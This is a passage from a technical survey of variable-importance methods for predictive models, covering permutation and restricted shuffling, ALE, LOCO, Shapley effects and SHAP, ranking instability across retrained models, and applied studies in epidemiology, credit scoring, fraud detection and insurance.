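Permuting one of two correlated inputs often creates combinations of values that are rare in the real data. If X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in only 0.3% of real rows. Shuffling X1 raises that share to about a third.

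An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Let Y = X1, and let X2 have a correlation of 0.99 with X1 and no effect of its own. The two models below make almost the same predictions on real data:

| Model | R² on real data | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X1 + (X1 − X2)² | 0.999 | 14 | 12 |

The squared term is close to zero in real rows because X1 and X2 are nearly equal. In shuffled rows it is often large, so an input that adds almost nothing to real predictions gets a score of 12. Checking the second model's accuracy on held-out data would not reveal the problem.

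Fitted models show similar instability. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* reports fitting a neural network to each of 100 samples of 200 rows from Zhu and Apley's simulation, in which two inputs lie close to the line x1 = x2 and the output is x1 + x2² plus noise. The two inputs contribute almost equally. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their permutation scores for the two inputs were nearly equal on average, as they should be, but could be far apart in individual samples. In the worst sample, the square roots of the scores were 0.20 for x1 and 0.93 for x2, which would wrongly suggest that x1 hardly matters.

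The size of the problem depends on the type of model. A random forest predicts averages of its training outputs, so its predictions stay within the range of those outputs, whereas a regression that contains products of inputs has no such limit.

### Restricted shuffling

Choosing new values that are plausible given the rest of the row can reduce extrapolation. Strobl and colleagues introduced one such method for random forests in 2008. It sorts rows into bins with similar values of the correlated inputs and shuffles the input only within each bin. With many correlated inputs, the bins must be wide to contain enough rows, which allows extrapolation again.

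Another method is to predict the input from all the others, shuffle the residuals among the rows, and add them back to the predictions. This works if the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other inputs, which is true of normally distributed inputs but not of most others. Borgonovo and colleagues show that for two inputs between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, some of the new values fall below 0 or above 1.

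Their own version avoids this by working with normal scores:

1. Replace each value with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the input's score from the other inputs' scores and shuffle the residuals.
3. Add the residuals back and convert the new scores to the original scale through their percentiles.

Every new value then lies within the input's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal. Inputs with a U-shaped relationship violate this condition. If Z = 3W² plus noise and W is symmetric around zero, the best prediction of W from Z is always zero. The residuals are then the values of W themselves, so shuffling them is the same as shuffling W without regard to Z.

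A third option is to use knockoffs, which are artificial inputs, generated without the output, that an analyst could swap for the real ones without changing the joint distribution of the inputs. Statisticians developed them to limit false discoveries when selecting inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues generate knockoffs from the normal scores and use them in place of shuffled values. Both methods require a model of how the inputs depend on each other, which free shuffling does not.

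### Two tests of restricted shuffling

Borgonovo and colleagues compared these methods on a linear function of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. X1 to X5 have a coefficient of 1, X6 has a coefficient of 0, and X7 to X10 have coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only X1 and X2 are correlated with each other. They fitted a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest to 2,000 rows and repeated the experiment 50 times.

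By this definition, the true importance is twice the ordinary total index. For X1 it is 0.167 when the correlation is 0 and 0.033 when it is 0.9. At 0.9, X1 therefore ranks below X7, whose coefficient is half as large. Free permutation did not show this drop. The scores for X1 and X2 stayed near 0.167 in the linear regression and the neural network, and they rose in the random forest. With restricted shuffling, the linear regression and the neural network gave nearly the true values, while the random forest's estimates were more variable.

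A linear regression fitted to a linear function extrapolates well, so its unchanged score of 0.167 is the correct value of twice the decorrelated index. It differs from 0.033 because the two kinds of shuffling measure different things. The rise in the forest's score is a distortion, since neither definition gives X1 a higher value when the correlation increases.

Extrapolation is easier to see in Borgonovo and colleagues' analysis of Boston house values, which has 13 inputs and 506 rows. A linear regression with all pairwise interactions had an R² of about 0.92 on test data. Under free permutation, the most important input was ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, with an importance of about 220, although the variance of the house values is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling with normal scores, the importance of ZN fell to 0.72 and that of the crime rate fell from about 95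 to 0.65. Property tax and access to highways then ranked highest.

Some of that fall would occur even without extrapolation, because restricted shuffling lowers the score of any input that the others can predict. But the predictions had a long tail of extreme values under free shuffling that disappeared under restricted shuffling, which suggests that extrapolation was a major cause. ZN still scored 54 with knockoffs, so the two remedies can give very different scores for the same model.

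Restricting the permutation had little effect on the random forest's results on these data. Its most important inputs were still the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms. For the neural network, highway access and property tax were the most important inputs under both kinds of permutation, but the score for highway access was about 300% higher under free permutation than under restricted permutation.

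Restricted shuffling therefore removes most of the extrapolation, but it then measures what LOCO measures. For standard normal inputs with a correlation of r and a slope of β, the score falls from 2β² to 2β²(1 − r²). With a slope of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2 to 0.38. Zhu and Apley consider this drop as serious a problem as extrapolation, especially if someone may later control the inputs separately. For example, temperature and pressure might always rise together in a factory's records, while its engineers plan to change only one of them.

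### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems by changing an input only slightly:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, predict the output with the input at the lower and upper ends of its interval, keep the other inputs at their real values, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval and add up the averages from left to right, which produces a curve.
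4. Use the variance of this curve over the data as the input's importance.

All the predictions are made at points close to real rows. For a linear model, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the input's coefficient β, so the importance is β² times the input's variance, however the inputs are correlated. The method needs two predictions per row for each input and no refitting.

But averaging hides interactions. Let Y = X1 + X2 + 2(X1 − ½)(X2 − ½), with independent inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The slope of Y with respect to X1 is 2X2, which ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1. The averaged curve has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, which leaves out the interaction. Zhu and Apley therefore keep the differences separate and link them across intervals into many curves. These curves have slopes from 0 to 2, and their combined variance is 1/9, or 0.111, which equals the total index times the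 output's variance.

With several other inputs, there are many ways to link the differences. The simplest joins the smallest differences in every interval, then the second smallest, and so on. If the model is jagged, as forests and boosted trees often are, this method joins random noise into steep curves and inflates the importance. An alternative uses a tree algorithm to link rows with similar values of the inputs that interact with X1, which smooths out some of the noise. In the neural network test, both versions' scores varied far less between samples than permutation scores did. In the worst sample, the square roots of the two versions' scores were 0.20 and 0.38.

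Borgonovo and colleagues tried simpler ALE measures with less success. One averages the squared differences without accumulating them, so its value depends on the number of intervals. For a slope of 1 on an input between 0 and 1, ten equal intervals give 0.005 and twenty give about 0.001, whereas the total index times the output's variance is 0.083. Another converts the differences to slopes before squaring them. In the ten-input test, it gave X1 and X2 the same importance as X3, X4 and X5 even when X1 and X2 were strongly correlated. This is the right answer for an analyst who wants each input's direct effect, because all five coefficients are 1, although Borgonovo and colleagues count it as a departure from the true ranking.

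### Removing correlation from the definition

Decorrelated LOCO calculates an input's importance as if that input were independent of the rest, while keeping each input's own distribution and the model's predictions. For a linear model, this importance depends only on the slope and the input's variance.

The definition is clear, but estimating the quantity requires predictions for combinations of input values that the data may not contain. In their 2021 paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated four models with 10,000 rows each and counted how often a confidence interval contained the true value. The direct method estimates the whole prediction function without assuming a form for it. The restricted method assumes that the input, or a few powers of it, enters the model linearly and in products with the other inputs.

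| Output, apart from noise | Direct, additive regression | Direct, forest | Restricted, additive regression | Restricted, forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2X³, with a near copy of X among the inputs | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 2X1X2, each correlated with another input | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Curves in X and Z, which are independent | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 2X² + XZ, with X and Z correlated | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

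The restricted method usually did better, though it failed badly with a forest on the first model. The third row shows that correlation is not the only difficulty. Its inputs are independent, so a free shuffle creates no impossible combinations of input values, yet the direct intervals missed the true value about 80% of the time.

In their later paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases. One comes from extrapolating into regions with little data. In a simulation with Y = 5W plus noise and another input equal to 3W² plus noise, decorrelated LOCO was much too small. The other comes from error in the fitted model. Halving that error roughly halves the bias of decorrelated LOCO, but cuts the bias of ordinary LOCO to about a quarter. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimates of the inputs' joint density,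 which are least reliable when the inputs are strongly correlated.

They ultimately recommend dividing ordinary LOCO by the part of an input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. This never requires predictions far from the data, and in a linear model it gives the input's squared coefficient, β². In nonlinear models, correlation still causes some distortion. For example, if Y = X1² and X1 has a correlation of 0.9 with an unused input, both standard normal, decorrelated LOCO is 2, ordinary LOCO is 0.69 and the adjusted version is 3.62. If two inputs are exact copies, the adjusted version is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

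LOCO also requires a new fit for every input, and the fits can be biased. Verdinelli and Wasserman tested random forests on a linear model with one input of interest and 20 others. The adjusted LOCO was too low, and the error grew with the correlation between the inputs. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely solved the problem.

Confidence intervals for LOCO are unreliable when its true value is near zero, which is where analysts decide whether to drop an input. LOCO is an average of squares, so its estimate behaves like the square of a sample mean. The estimate is roughly normal when the true value is well above zero, but at zero it is skewed and shrinks faster as data accumulate. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no interval that is accurate and efficient in both situations. They widen their interval by a margin proportional to 1/√n, which keeps it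 valid but makes weak inputs harder to detect.

### Disentangled importance

Du and colleagues transform the inputs instead of changing how the model handles them. They replace the original inputs with independent variables, compute the total index of each, and assign the results back to the original inputs according to how strongly each input varies with each new variable. The transformation comes from optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving probability as little as possible.

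For a linear model with normal inputs, the simplest version of this procedure has the same three steps as Johnson's relative weights. It therefore gives credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. The table compares the exact values for the river and reservoir examples, with a correlation of 0.9 in both:

| Measure | River, own rain | River, next valley | Reservoir, inflow | Reservoir, release |
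| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free permutation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Restricted permutation | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Decorrelated LOCO and ALE | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

Only disentangled importance assigns any importance to rain in the next valley, as Du and colleagues intend. They want to show which measurements carry the information behind a prediction, for example when several genes reflect one biological process. They warn that a high score does not mean the input is indispensable or belongs in a reduced model.

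The method needs no refitting for each input, and Du and colleagues rate it as needing less computation than LOCO and restricted permutation. But the scores depend on the chosen transformation. Suppose two inputs are exact copies and the model uses only the first. If the first new variable equals the shared value and the second is unrelated noise, each copy receives the full variance of the predictions. Under the symmetric transformation behind Johnson's weights, each input's score approaches half that variance as their correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues accept that different settings define different measures, so anyone reporting a disentangled score also has to report the transport cost, the distribution of the new variables and the amount of smoothing.

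## Shapley measures and the stability of rankings

Permutation importance and LOCO measure what an input adds when all the other inputs are present. The Shapley value averages what the input adds over every set of other inputs, from none to all. Shapley values always sum to the total contribution of all the inputs, and the inputs in a pure interaction always receive credit. But if inputs are correlated, the Shapley value can credit one that the model never uses. If two correlated inputs matter about equally, retraining the model can reverse their order, whichever measure the analyst uses.

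### A calculation with two inputs

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group among its members. For a model, the members are the inputs, and the analyst chooses a function v(S) that gives the worth of any set S of inputs. As in LMG, each input receives its average rise in v over all orders of entry. Two inputs have two orders, so

Shapley value of X1 = ½[v(X1) − v(no inputs)] + ½[v(X1, X2) − v(X2)]

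Take Y = X1 + X1X2, where the inputs are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. Let v(S) be the variance of the best prediction of Y from the inputs in S. From X1 alone, the best prediction is X1, with a variance of 1. From X2 alone, it is always 0, with a variance of 0. Both inputs together give Y itself, with a variance of 2. The Shapley values are

- X1: ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1.5
- X2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 0.5

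X1 gets all the variance that it produces alone, plus half of the variance due to the interaction. With d inputs, the formula is

Shapley value of Xj = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S and Xj) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that leave out Xj, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before Xj.

The choice of the value function v determines what the shares mean. Shapley effects divide the output variance, computed over all runs, among the inputs. SHAP divides a single prediction, and analysts often average its values over many predictions to rank the inputs.

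### Shapley effects

Il Idrissi and colleagues credit Art Owen with proposing v(S) = Var(E[Y | inputs in S])/Var(Y) in 2014. In a linear model, this gives the LMG shares. Because E[Y | inputs in S] is the best prediction of Y from those inputs using a function of any shape, the definition also covers curves and interactions.

With independent inputs, the inputs in an interaction share its variance equally, so each Shapley effect lies between the first-order index and the total index. For the Ishigami function, the exact values are:

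| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| x2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Sum | 0.76 | 1 | 1.24 |

Owen (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, argues for also using Shapley effects when inputs are correlated. They exist for any function with a finite variance and are never negative, whereas other ways of splitting the variance among correlated inputs can give negative shares.

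For two inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of the first-order and total indices, even if the inputs are correlated. In the river example without noise, Y = X1. If rainfall in the next valley, X2, has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, the first-order indices of X1 and X2 are 1 and 0.81 and their total indices are 0.19 and 0, so their Shapley effects are 0.595 and 0.405. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive the general formulas for a correlation r, 1 − r²/2 and r²/2.

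With three inputs, the Shapley effect can fall outside the range between the first-order and total indices. One of Iooss and Prieur's examples is Y = X1 + X2X3, with normal inputs, where X1 and X3 are correlated. If all the variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.71, the first-order and total indices of X3 are both 0.25, but its Shapley effect is 0.29. Neither index measures what X3 adds when X2 is already present and X1 is not. X3 adds most in that case, because it completes the product and also stands in for X1.

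### Four cases with one awkward answer

Verdinelli and Wasserman test the Shapley value on Y = βX1 + γ(X2 + … + Xd) plus noise. Their v is the variance that a set of inputs explains, without dividing by Var(Y). The table gives the values for X1 when there are ten inputs, each with variance 1, and every non-zero slope is 1.

| Inputs that the model uses | Relation among the inputs | LOCO of X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
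| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| only X1 | independent | 1 | 1 |
| only X1 | identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| all except X1 | independent | 0 | 0 |
| all except X1 | identical | 0 | 8.1 |

Both measures give the right answer for independent inputs. With identical inputs, X1 gets only 0.1 when the model uses nothing else, and 8.1 when the model doesn't use it at all. (Verdinelli and Wasserman print γ²d² for the last value, which would be 100, but ten identical inputs have to share an explained variance of 81 equally.)

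The 8.1 looks large because nine identical inputs add up to a large signal. X1's share of the explained variance is 10% in both cases with identical inputs, and it would be half with only two inputs. The two cases produce the same data apart from the scale of the signal, so no measure based on the data alone could distinguish them.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated LOCO has the desired values, 1 when the model uses X1 and 0 when it doesn't, but when the inputs are identical, any confidence interval for it would be infinitely long. They would rather report that the importance of X1 cannot be estimated than that it is small, and they acknowledge this is "a matter of opinion".

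They also object to the averaging. With squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO over all the smaller models, most of which predict badly and none of which anyone intends to use. It also takes a lot of computation, because accurate estimates require a number of refits proportional to the number of rows. These are good reasons to prefer LOCO when deciding whether to drop one input, but they matter less to someone who needs shares that add up.

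### Information or function

Iooss and Prieur treat shared credit as the intended result. They assume that changing the distribution of one input always affects the inputs correlated with it. Learning X2 then reduces the uncertainty about Y whether or not the formula for Y contains X2. A Shapley effect near zero means the input contributes almost nothing, whether through interactions or correlations.

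Clouvel and colleagues give a practical example from a reactor, where engineers measure the power of some fuel assemblies and use the results to reconstruct the power of the rest. Assemblies next to a measured and influential one score higher on Johnson's weights, which approximate the Shapley shares, than on squared regression coefficients, because they carry information about their neighbour even if their own neutrons matter less. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the same dispute in machine learning, where Adler and colleagues hold that a measure should detect such indirect influence.

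This defence works for a planner choosing where to put gauges. A gauge in the next valley does help to predict the river's depth, so 0.405 is a reasonable score. But for an engineer who wants to know whether diverting the next valley's rain would lower the river, the right score is 0. The Shapley effect alone doesn't show whether X2 matters only through its correlation with X1. Its first-order index of 0.81 and total index of 0 together show that it does.

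### Proportional marginal effects

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes a measure that still divides the variance into shares but gives zero to an unused input. The measure extends PMVD to nonlinear models by averaging over the same orders of entry with unequal weights. With two inputs, these weights make each input's share proportional to its total index. In the noiseless river, the total indices are 0.19 and 0, so the shares are 1 and 0. For Y = X1 + X1X2, the total indices are 1 and 0.5, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, compared with Shapley effects of 3/4 and 1/4.

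This measure also cannot distinguish exact copies. If X1 and X2 are identical, both have a total index of zero whichever one the model uses, and by symmetry they receive equal shares.

Clouvel and colleagues compared Shapley effects with proportional marginal effects on a model of an optical filter with 13 layers, using 1,000 runs. The inputs were the manufacturing errors in the layers, which had correlations of about 0.95. The Shapley effects were all between 5.8% and 10.9%, whereas the proportional marginal effects ranged from 2.1% to 23.4%. A 5% cutoff therefore removed seven inputs based on the proportional marginal effects and none based on the Shapley effects. A Gaussian process fitted to the remaining six inputs still had a Q² of 98.8%, compared with 99.5% for all 13.

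This result favours the proportional effects less than it seems to, because the same seven layers also have the lowest Shapley effects. Both measures therefore supported the same cut, and only the 5% threshold made them look different. Estimation error also kept every proportional effect above zero, so in practice an analyst still has to decide how small a share to treat as zero.

Computing either measure requires estimating the variance explained by every subset of the d inputs, or 2^d estimates. Analysts can get these from an existing sample by comparing each run with its nearest neighbours, which introduces some bias, or by running a metamodel many times. Iooss and Prieur tested metamodels on the Ishigami function with correlated inputs. The estimates were accurate with 200 training runs, when the metamodel had a Q² of 0.98, but got worse quickly with 100 or 50.

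### SHAP and the missing inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, explains one prediction at a time. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that the SHAP values for a row add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. The function v(S) is the expected prediction given only the row's values for the inputs in S, so SHAP must fill in the other inputs. Interventional SHAP draws them from the data without regard to the values in S, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given those values.

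Suppose a model predicts the river's depth as X1, the correlation between rainfall in the two valleys is 0.9, and on one day the rainfall in both is 2 standard deviations above its mean. The prediction is then 2 above average.

| Quantity | Interventional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(no inputs) | 0 | 0 |
| v(X1) | 2 | 2 |
| v(X2) | 0 | 1.8 |
| v(X1, X2) | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP value of X1 | 2 | 1.1 |
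| SHAP value of X2 | 0 | 0.9 |

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither is better in general. They give the examples of credit scoring, which needs values that describe the model, and biological discovery, which needs values that describe the data. Their position is the most sensible because the two versions measure different things.

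To rank inputs, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over many rows. This average can rank inputs differently from their shares of variance. In the earlier flood example, if an embankment failure costs 10 million euros instead of 20 million, failure accounts for 52% of the variance and rainfall for 48%. But the average absolute SHAP values are 1.8 million euros for failure and 2.5 million for rainfall, so rainfall ranks first. The rankings differ because variance squares each deviation, which gives more weight to rare, large losses.

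### A prediction of minus 1,000

Like free permutation, interventional SHAP mixes values from different rows, so it extrapolates. Borgonovo and colleagues show the consequences for their linear regression on the Boston data. House 63 has a value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and the regression predicts 6.0, but the house's SHAP value for property tax is 448.

Some of the artificial rows behind that number have predictions far outside the range of real prices. One is about −1,000, a price of minus one million dollars. The SHAP values for house 63 must add up to about −16, the difference between its prediction and the average, so large negative values for other inputs must offset the 448. Across the dataset, the values for highway access go as low as about −400. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the individual values make sense.

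Extrapolation had little effect on the neural network and random forest that Borgonovo and colleagues fitted to the same data. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible rows in principle, but for every subset of the inputs it requires the distribution of the remaining inputs given that subset. The 13 inputs here have 8,192 subsets, and the analyst has only 506 rows from which to estimate those distributions.

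### Faithful, stable and complete

Even a SHAP value with no extrapolation error describes only one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that with collinear inputs no ranking can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input more importance than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
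- Complete: the ranking puts one input of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The proof assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two inputs in a collinear group, training can produce one model that gives X1 more importance and another that gives X2 more. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two inputs higher, say X1.
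2. Because it is stable, it puts X1 higher for every model.
3. But some model gives X2 more importance, and a faithful ranking must put X2 higher for that model, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. It applies to any importance score, including permutation importance, and doesn't depend on how the model works.

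The proof is short, and the theorem's relevance depends mainly on when the Rashomon property holds. If two inputs play exactly symmetric roles in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model that predicts equally well, with their importances reversed. Real inputs are rarely that symmetric. The definition of stability is also strict, since one reversal in a thousand training runs violates it. The theorem therefore shows that reversals are possible, but experiments are needed to measure how common they are.

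Caraker and colleagues also predict how unequal the importances will be, which takes stronger assumptions. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains that whichever correlated input the model uses first gains an advantage that builds up over later trees. If importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on an input, and the splits follow a particular formula, the leading input gets 1/(1 − r²) times the importance of the other, where r is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is 5.3. In simulations, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. The formula therefore predicts the size of the imbalance poorly, but the core theorem doesn't rely on it.

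### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, varying only the random seed, then ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 inputs and 40 of the other 43.

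A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of inputs, and a dataset with 100 inputs has many more pairs than one with ten. The unstable pair may also sit near the bottom of the ranking, where nobody would act on it. The survey shows that some part of the ranking is usually unreliable, not that the top input changes in two-thirds of datasets.

Correlation alone doesn't cause reversals. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. In Lending Club's loan data, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and their order never changed. Reversals also require some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, every seed produced the same ranking. The reversals returned when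 they trained models on different subsets of the rows.

Changing the measure or the type of model doesn't make the rankings more stable. On the breast cancer data, permutation importance was unstable for 91% of pairs, compared with 41% for SHAP, and SHAP values from neural networks were unstable for 87%. Conditional SHAP makes the importances of correlated inputs more equal, but their order can still reverse between two models that each rely on a different input.

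Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% would have received a different main reason for refusal depending on which model the lender used.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose measuring this kind of instability with the score 1/(1 + D), where D is the average change in an explanation after a small change to the data or model. They found that SHAP was often unstable when inputs were redundant or the model had a minor update. The score can identify unreliable explanations, but it can't confirm that an explanation is correct, because one that never changed would score a perfect 1 even if it were wrong.

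### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up completeness:

1. Train M models with different random seeds, usually at least 25.
2. Compute each input's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and average these over the models.
3. For each pair of inputs, divide the mean difference in importance by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, report a tie.

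In simulations with groups of five correlated inputs, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals within groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. When two inputs have symmetric roles, a tie also describes the data correctly, because neither input is more important in the population.

Most of the computation goes into training the models. To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, the number of models averaged, M, must be about 2.7(σ/Δ)², where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For the two tumour measurements, this means about 120 models. Their order still reversed 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average used the same models and the order could not change. They estimate that starting with five models and adding more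 only for doubtful pairs would reduce the typical number to about 12.

The average also describes what this kind of model tends to learn from the data, which may differ from what the deployed model does. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant can't rely on 24 other models that played no part in the decision. For such cases, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the deployed model's SHAP values with a warning about which inputs could swap ranks after retraining.

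## How practitioners choose and check a measure

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how analysts rank inputs in epidemiology, credit scoring, fraud detection and insurance. All use reasonable measures, but their checks often don't test the conditions those measures depend on.

### Contacts in an epidemic model

Vizi, Korir and colleagues (2025), in *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis in Age Stratified Epidemic Models*, use PRCC to find out which age groups' contacts matter most in an epidemic. Their inputs come from a contact matrix, which records how often people in each age group meet people in every other. With 16 age groups there are 136 distinct pairs. The procedure has four steps:

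1. For each pair, draw a percentage cut in contacts outside the home. The cuts are independent and all come from the same range.
2. Run the epidemic model on 10,000 such matrices and record an output, such as the peak number of infections.
3. Compute the PRCC between each pair's cut and the output.
4. Give each age group the median PRCC of its 16 pairs, with less weight on pairs that have high p-values.

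In a COVID-19 model of Hungary, the peak demand for intensive care was most sensitive to the contacts of people aged 30 to 44. Contacts of 15- to 19-year-olds also mattered in a mild epidemic, but much less in a severe one.

PRCC suits this design because the inputs are independent by construction and, according to Vizi and colleagues, cutting any pair's contacts lowered the outputs in every scenario. Total indices would be hard to estimate with the same number of runs, because pick-freeze with 136 inputs would divide 10,000 runs into 138 samples of only 72. But the main text gives no R² for the rank regressions. Since PRCCs rise with the quality of the fit, their sizes cannot be compared between the mild and severe epidemics, although the order of the inputs within each epidemic can be.

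The median could hide an important pair. Suppose one age group has a PRCC of 0.9 for contacts within the group and 0.1 for the other 15 pairs. Its median is 0.1, so it ranks below a group with 0.2 everywhere. This is a realistic worry because people mix mostly with others of their own age. The "confidence interval" around each median doesn't help, because it is the interquartile range of the group's PRCCs and doesn't measure sampling error.

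Vizi and colleagues want the ranking to guide future contact surveys, so the ranges should be wider for age groups whose contacts are poorly known. If every pair of age groups has the same percentage range, the ranking shows where cutting contacts has the most effect, which may not be where better data would help most.

### A correlation filter in credit scoring

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, want a credit model simple enough for a regulator to follow. They train boosted trees on 87 inputs from Lending Club's loan data, rank the inputs by SHAP, and use the top ten in an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Using more than ten inputs did not substantially improve the model.

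Because SHAP can divide credit unpredictably between correlated inputs, they also try a correlation filter. It starts with the 25 highest-ranked inputs and removes the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair until 20 remain. It never removes a top-ten input, so the ten-input model stays the same. They compare the 20-input models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter. The filter raised the EBM's AUC from 0.6720 to 0.6725 and that of the boosted trees from 0.6641 to 0.6658. Without intervals, we can't tell whether such small gains would remain after retraining.

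The top ten also include "rents" and "has a mortgage", two yes-or-no columns made from one question about housing, so they are bound to be correlated. It would be better to score such columns as a group by adding their SHAP values within each row, then averaging the absolute values of those totals across rows.

In the same study, logistic regression, boosted trees and the EBM shared nine of their top ten inputs, and adding pairwise interactions improved the EBM very little. On these data, ranking inputs by standardized logistic coefficients would have selected almost the same ones as SHAP.

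### A high ξ but a low rank in fraud detection

Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, study 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. For privacy, most of the inputs are anonymous combinations of the original variables. Two of them, V17 and V12, have ξ values of 0.56 and 0.51 with fraud. The trained EBM uses V12 heavily but ranks V17 only 22nd, and Fazel and colleagues drop V17 from their final model. That model uses 18 inputs and has an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.981 for the model with all 30.

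For a yes-or-no outcome, the limit of ξ equals the first-order index, so V17 alone explains about 56% of the variance in fraud. The Pearson correlations in the study range from −0.53 to 0.4, so a straight line in any one input explains at most 28% of that variance. A linear screen would therefore have understated this relationship. Sorting the transactions by V17 groups the 492 frauds into roughly 216 unbroken runs, whereas sorting by an unrelated input would leave nearly all of them isolated.

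V17 can still be unnecessary if other inputs identify the same frauds. Or the EBM may have relied on V12 by chance and would rely on V17 if retrained. Fazel and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by retraining with new seeds, and by leaving out V12 and V17, first separately and then together.

They do check for collinearity. The transaction amount has a variance inflation factor of 11.5, so the other columns predict 91% of its variance. They respond by rescaling the inputs and using a tree-based model. But rescaling an input cannot reduce its variance inflation factor, because correlations don't depend on units. Trees can predict well from collinear inputs, but their importance scores may still be unstable.

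### Tied values in insurance data

ξ is also cheap enough to screen inputs before training any model, which is how Guo, Dong and Quan (2026), in *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot*, use it for insurance claims. Most policyholders claim nothing, so most outputs tie at zero. In tests with about 90% zeros, Guo and colleagues found that the ties pushed ξ towards zero for every input, and that the way of breaking ties could affect which inputs passed the screen.

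They break ties among input values at random, average 20 repetitions, and rank tied outputs by file order. Averaging reduces the noise, but ranking the zeros by file order creates a bias. Suppose an input determines every claim exactly and 90% of the claims are zero. The arbitrary ranks of the zeros vary so much that ξ is about 0.19 in a large sample. Chatterjee's formula for ties gives equal outputs equal ranks, and ξ is then close to 1.

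Guo and colleagues tested the screen on simulated data with known informative inputs, using three datasets, four patterns of missing values and two ways of handling missing values. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the procedure dropped at least one informative input. Some of these inputs may have failed a separate limit on missing values, but that limit can't explain every case. In one combination, the procedure kept a single informative input and dropped two others that had fewer missing values. That combination also had the lowest coefficient error of the 24, because the error covers only the inputs that the screen keeps.

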